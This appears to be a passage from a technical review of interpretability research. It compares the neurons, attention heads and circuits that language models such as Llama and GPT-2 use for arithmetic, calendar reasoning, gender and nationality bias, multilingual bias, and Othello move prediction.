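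They conclude that the main bottleneck is calculation rather than understanding the problem. The comparison somewhat favours expressions, because a model gets a new forward pass for each token it writes, and an expression takes several tokens while a short number takes only one or a few.

Cheng and colleagues also traced simple word problems through a single pass of Llama-3 8B. At the last position, information about the operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, and the operands followed in layers 15 and 16. The MLP in layer 18 then had the largest effect on the answer. To test this order, they copied the last position's vector from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. The probability of 18, the sum of 11 and 7, peaked when they copied at layer 14, because this moved the operation without the operands. Copying at later layers also moved the operands, and the model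 answered 8.

The same experiment worked between problems with letters and problems with numbers. Copying the vector from an $x - y$ problem into a 5 + 3 problem made the model more likely to answer 2 than 8. This is stronger evidence of reuse than repairing a wrong answer, because the letter problem contained no numerical answer to copy, so the model had to apply the copied operation to 5 and 3.

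If a model gets a word problem wrong because it infers the wrong operation, the error occurs before the late neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied. Those neurons could then be working normally on the wrong calculation.

### Months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B also uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle at the position of the month's name, so it could have found the answer by moving six steps around that circle instead.

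They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines its inputs. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping only the starting month changed the answer as expected in 93% of cases, and swapping only the number of months did so in 98%. Just after this MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could swap the resulting month. The same change occurred at this layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

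Next, they copied activations between tasks. Copying part of the layer 18 vector from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14 or 114. Copying from months to addition produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. A mechanism that only moved around a circle of 12 months would not be expected to do this.

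This two-step method can explain many of the model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but 55.0% when it had to continue past December. Copying into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum for 63% of the months questions it got wrong, which suggests that the model could often add the numbers but failed to convert the sum to a month. For example, to find the month twenty months after October, it would need to convert 30 to June.

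### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then looked for layer 18 neurons whose value vectors point strongly into the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer. With one exception, which they left out, every neuron that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours was among these 28. The table shows accuracy after ablation, with operands up to 100 for addition and steps of up to one full cycle for the other tasks:

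| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other layer 18 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Zeroing these 28 neurons hurt performance much more than zeroing the roughly 14,000 others in the layer, which is strong evidence that all four tasks depend on them. When the others were zeroed, most of the extra errors in addition involved large operands, so the 28 probably don't include some neurons that help represent size.

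The neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even when the task has a cycle of 7, 12 or 24. Neuron 8887, for example, has a period of 5, and its activation is the product of two projections. In the hours task, one projection responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both respond for six hours after 15:00, and their product helps indicate that the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The outputs of all the neurons in the period-5 group add up to a point on a circle with period 5.

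This partly fills the gap in the evidence for trigonometric addition by identifying neurons that combine two periodic inputs into a periodic sum. The same neurons would also fit the label "modulo heuristic". But each group has a fixed function, finding the sum's position within one period, so this part of the model looks more organised than an unordered bag of heuristics.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving its activations around the circles they had found for addition. This worked on average for months, weekdays and hours, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. The method also largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January", so the circles alone may not determine the answer.

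Weekdays are the least clear case. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday problems to addition problems, the results were 4 higher than expected with Monday as 1, as if Monday were 5. Moving activations around the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2 instead of 5. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The ablations still show that weekday problems depend on the same neurons. The study covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

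### Images and text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared image and text versions of five tasks, including arithmetic, in three models that accept both formats and have 7 to 12 billion parameters. The arithmetic images showed a calculation such as "56 + 14" on a white background. For each task and format, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, counting a neuron or attention head separately at each position.

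On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components, after correction for chance. The overlap was close to zero where the models processed the image or the corresponding text, 12% where they processed the question, and 38% at the last position, where they produced the answer.

Different components can do the same job, so counting shared neurons may underestimate how much of a method two formats share. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the image and text circuits, faithfulness stayed high. It also stayed high when they swapped the parts that produce the answer. But swapping the parts that process the image and the text lowered faithfulness to the level of random components.

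The models were usually less accurate with images than with text, and the researchers traced part of this gap to timing. An image's vectors gradually become more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after the model has already moved information to later positions. Copying these late image vectors back into earlier layers raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap. Some of this gain may come from selection, since the researchers tried many pairs of layers and kept the best. The same procedure usually helped less with text, which suggests that the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. At least some of these models' failures begin while they process the problem, before the components that produce the answer become active.

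## What arithmetic, gender bias and other tasks share

The neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B add numbers also help it count months, but counting months is a kind of addition. Choosing between "she" and "he" involves no addition, though a model could still use some of the same components for it as for completing "3+5=". It could also use different components that do similar jobs in the same order. Or the two tasks could be alike only in that many small contributions add up to the answer.

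### Two neurons that unrelated tasks need

While looking for the neurons behind gender bias in Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found two in layer 2 (numbers 4090 and 7003) that also strongly affect other tasks. When they set both to zero, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic and from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension, and the model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1. They call such neurons *general neurons*. Switching off the 50 neurons with the largest activations, which probably include these two, had almost the same effect on both scores (7.2% and 31.5%).

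The damage spreads through later layers. In "3+5=", the activation of the layer 19 neuron that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48, and that of the one in layer 25 fell from 8.43 to 3.97. The activations of two earlier neurons that carry information about 3 and 5 changed sign, so these neurons slightly suppressed the words they normally promote. For comparison, Yu and Ananiadou edited a layer 4 neuron they found using the prompt "The nurse is a". This changed the activations of the two earlier neurons by only 0.8% on average, and the model still answered 8.

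So arithmetic and gender prediction share components, but not a heuristic. A heuristic has to respond to a pattern in the input, and the two general neurons don't. Both tasks need these neurons, but they act at the marker that opens the text. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at this marker is the same whatever follows it. The neurons' activations there are exactly the same for "3+5=" as for "The nurse is a", so they carry no information about the numbers or the nurse.

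It is less clear what these two neurons contribute. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that they raise the probabilities of common words. Another possibility is that they keep attention heads working normally. Heads often direct most of their attention to the first token when they have nothing useful to copy, so changing the vector there could alter the output of many heads at once. This would fit Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8B works badly when its positions can't attend to the opening marker, but nobody has tested the explanation on these two neurons.

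The usual methods for finding arithmetic circuits would miss this role. Every prompt produces the same neuron values at the opening marker, so patching and mean ablation replace each value with itself. Only an ablation that sets the neurons to zero, or to some other unusual value, shows that arithmetic depends on them.

### When circuits overlap

Two tasks share more than basic support if the same components do the same job in both. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a good example in two tasks performed by GPT-2 Medium. One is to supply the missing name in sentences like the one about John buying flowers for Mary. The other is to give the colour of one of three listed objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

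Together, the two circuits contain 32 attention heads, 25 of which (78%) belong to both. In each task, some heads detect a repeated word, such as "John" or "pencil", and later "mover" heads copy the answer from the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in what determines which word the mover heads copy. In the name task, three "inhibition" heads direct the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads pass them information about which object the question is about.

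GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They had to know which colours were wrong to do this, so the higher accuracy alone is not very informative. But the mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as we would expect if the inhibition heads worked the same way as in the name task.

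In both of these tasks, the model ends by copying a word from the prompt. It can't do this for "3+5=" or "The nurse said that", because the next word or number isn't in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues also mention a numerical task, Greater-Than, in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The circuit for this task in GPT-2 small has essentially nothing in common with the one for names.

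Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 small, including Greater-Than and the nurse prompts. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on the other tasks. Every pair of circuits shared at least a quarter of their combined attention heads and MLP layers, though often only 5% to 15% of their connections. The circuits worked well on closely related tasks, such as Greater-Than with prices instead of years. For most of the remaining pairs of tasks, which include gender bias with the numerical tasks, faithfulness was near zero despite the shared components.

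Larger overlaps can mislead too. The circuit for naming the country of a capital city shares 58% of its components with the circuit for naming a category, as in completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, so a single overlap figure cannot predict both results. The category circuit is much larger than the others, which may also be why it did moderately well on gender bias. Overlap also counts every connection equally, although a few, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, matter much more than most.

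Shared components may also reflect the form of the answer more than how the model reaches it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a symbolic task and a version in ordinary language share some heads, but both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so these heads may only help to produce those words.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Even if a head clearly matters for a task, it may not carry the part of the computation that researchers attribute to it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

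In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five selected heads made the right answers to clock-time questions about 6.5 times less likely, and those to other kinds of question at most 1.6 times less likely. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the effect. The type of question could also be decoded from the selected heads. Many researchers would treat these results together as good evidence that the leading head handles time arithmetic.

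Quirke then copied the leading head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, which made the answer to the addition question about 3.4 times as likely. Copying from a question with the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect (3.8 times), so the head was moving general information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add.

The full version of this test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and none of those showed clean transfer. A model may still have a portable representation of an operation. Cheng and colleagues moved one between prompts in Llama-3 8B, but they copied the whole residual stream vector, which contains the combined output of many heads. The instruction to add may be spread across several heads, none of which can transfer it alone.

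### The same layout in Llama-7B

Since Yu and Ananiadou traced both "3+5=" and "The nurse is a" through Llama-7B, the two routes can be compared within one model:

| Stage | "3+5=" | "The nurse is a" |
|---|---|---|
| Early neurons add information about a word | Layer 11, neuron 2258; layer 12, neuron 4072 | Layer 11, neuron 17; layer 14, neuron 6938 |
| A head helps bring it to the last position | Layer 17, head 22 | Layer 18, head 7 |
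| Later neurons promote the answer | Layer 19, neuron 5769; layer 25, neuron 7164; layer 28, neuron 3696 | Layer 20, neuron 3114 |

The tasks share none of the listed components, but their stages are similar and occur at similar depths. Yu and Ananiadou note that these stages also match those other researchers have described for factual recall.

Much of this similarity follows from how transformers work, since any task that depends on an earlier word requires moving information from that word's position to the last one. The method may add to the similarity because it is designed to find late neurons that promote the answer, attention heads that feed those neurons, and early neurons that activate those heads.

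But the architecture does not determine when the transfer happens. A model with 32 layers could move "nurse" to the last position in layer 3 and do the remaining computation at that position. So it is a real similarity that both transfers occur just past the middle of the model, though each detailed route comes from only one or two prompts. The similarity may not hold in other models, since most of the gender heads that Chintam and colleagues found in GPT-2 small were in the last third of the model.

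The two routes also differ in what the heads deliver. The main gender unit in head 7 of layer 18 already contributes part of the answer, so gender prediction may need little more than amplification after the transfer. For "226 - 68 =" in Llama3-8B, the heads mainly deliver two numbers, and the MLP layers still have to do a substantial calculation to combine them.

### Bias components under new wordings and new training

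Vig et al. and Chintam et al. used different gender datasets and found mostly different heads in GPT-2 Small. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) examined how general this problem is by comparing gender bias with nationality bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They used attribution patching to rank connections on prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "Afghan people are so".

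The most important connections for gender and nationality hardly overlapped in any model. The gender connections stayed largely the same in a second sentence, where the doctor performed a miracle and everyone "praised" instead. The nationality connections changed almost completely when the sentence began with "As expected". This comparison is a little unfair, because the second nationality sentence has an extra phrase, while the two gender sentences have the same structure and length.

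The kind of word the model has to produce could explain much of this pattern. For gender, Chandna and colleagues measured the total probability of male words among the ten most likely next words, not the gap between male and female words. A connection that helps the model produce any pronoun could therefore score highly. Both gender sentences need a pronoun next, whereas "Afghan people are so" needs an adjective. Veloso and Schütze saw a similar effect within gender bias, where asking Llama for "female" instead of "she" changed most of the important neurons.

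Chandna and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the models on Shakespeare noticeably changed which connections ranked highest but did not change the models' nationality bias. Either a model can produce the same bias through different connections, or the ranking is sensitive to changes that barely affect the bias.

*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability in "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". It compares the 300 highest-ranked connections for positive "we" continuations with the 300 for negative "they" continuations. The two sets shared 76% of their connections in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 7B and 33% in Llama-3 8B. Chance would give less than 1%, so even the lowest figure indicates real sharing. The overlap was lower in larger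 models, but the models also differ in training data and architecture, so size may not be the cause.

After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its "we" connections, while Llama-2 kept 2%. After fine-tuning intended to remove the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its original "we" connections but 84% of those for the combined bias. This is hard to reconcile with a stable circuit made of a "we" part and a "they" part. Ranking the connections again on a second sample of prompts, without changing the model, would show how much of this variation is noise.

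Replacing the activations of the top-ranked 1% of connections lowered the bias score by 35.6% in Llama-3, compared with 9.9% for random connections, so the ranking does identify connections that affect the bias. Both replacements also harmed general language ability, so damage to another task doesn't by itself show that the task shares a specific mechanism with the bias.

The studies don't agree on where bias is located either. In GPT-2 Small, Chandna and colleagues found most of the important connections in layers 2 to 6, whereas Prama and colleagues found a peak around layers 8 and 9. Both used attribution patching, but their prompts and measures of bias differed.

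### Languages and social groups

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for bias neurons in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. The models had to fill in the first word of sentences such as "___ are always too sensitive about things". The researchers used integrated gap gradients to identify the 500 neurons that contributed most to the stereotypical answer.

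Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of their 500 neurons. Two random sets would share less than one neuron on average, so bias in different languages has some components in common, but most are specific to one language. English and Chinese had the largest overlap in Llama (30.6%), while pairs with Filipino generally had little overlap. Gamboa and colleagues think this is because models see much less Filipino text in training. But their Filipino data covered only gender and sexuality, while the data for the other languages also covered topics such as religion and age, so some of the difference may come from the topics.

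The neurons for different kinds of bias overlapped by 11.4% to 80.8%, more than those for different languages did. This seems to conflict with the separate gender and nationality connections that Chandna and colleagues found, but all the prompts in the multilingual study asked for a word that names a social group, while the earlier study compared pronouns with adjectives. In Llama, most of the bias neurons were in the last two layers, close to the output, where neurons would naturally depend on the language and type of word the model has to produce. The associations themselves could have more in common in earlier layers.

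Gamboa and colleagues suggest that gender, nationality and social class biases are central because the neurons for these biases overlap most with those for other biases. This holds for gender in Llama and Olmo, but in Gemma, gender had the lowest average overlap of the seven kinds of bias. High overlap also doesn't show that one kind of bias influences another. Testing that would require switching off gender-specific neurons and measuring bias about religion or age.

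### A bag of heuristics for Othello

Even if arithmetic and gender bias share few task-specific components, the model may handle both by adding up many small contributions. But that is true of almost any task, because every transformer adds up the outputs of its layers. A more informative claim would be that the contributions come from separate simple rules. This fits the arithmetic neurons fairly well, but many of the gender neurons seem to carry the same signal.

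The clearest comparison outside language is OthelloGPT, an 8-layer transformer that researchers trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It has to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown the board. According to the LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, it works out the board's state using many independent rules, each covering a small area. The researchers could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm, but they considered a bag of heuristics more likely.

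Other neurons use the board state to compute which moves are legal. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A neuron can detect one such pattern. For example, D3 is a legal move if it is empty, D4 holds an opponent's disc and D5 holds one of the player's. The researchers found neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 and confirmed their role by intervening on them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends this work with decision trees, which try to predict a neuron's activation from a series of simple questions about the board. This would be a useful test for arithmetic neurons too, since a good prediction is stronger evidence of what a neuron does than a label such as "result range".

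OthelloGPT shows that a transformer can learn a collection of local rules for a task that has an exact general procedure, even with no language in its training data. Learning such rules therefore doesn't depend on the irregularities of ordinary text. This result doesn't show that Llama's arithmetic is unorganised or that gender bias works in the same way. The rules for legal moves can also be exact, unlike a neuron that roughly detects results from 150 to 180. On a standard board, 960 patterns like the one for D3 cover every possible legal move. A network that represented the board state correctly and detected all 960 patterns perfectly would never make a mistake, so its bag of rules would also be a complete algorithm.

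One comment on the LessWrong post argues that a collection of heuristics may be close to the best solution OthelloGPT's architecture allows. Another suggests looking for a later switch to a general method, like the switch seen in small networks trained on modular addition.

Transformers trained on board games can also learn to look ahead, which is more structured than applying local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that its choice in some positions depends on these representations. Whether local rules are enough may depend partly on the task, since a good chess move depends on what can happen several moves later, while the legality of an Othello move depends only on the current board.
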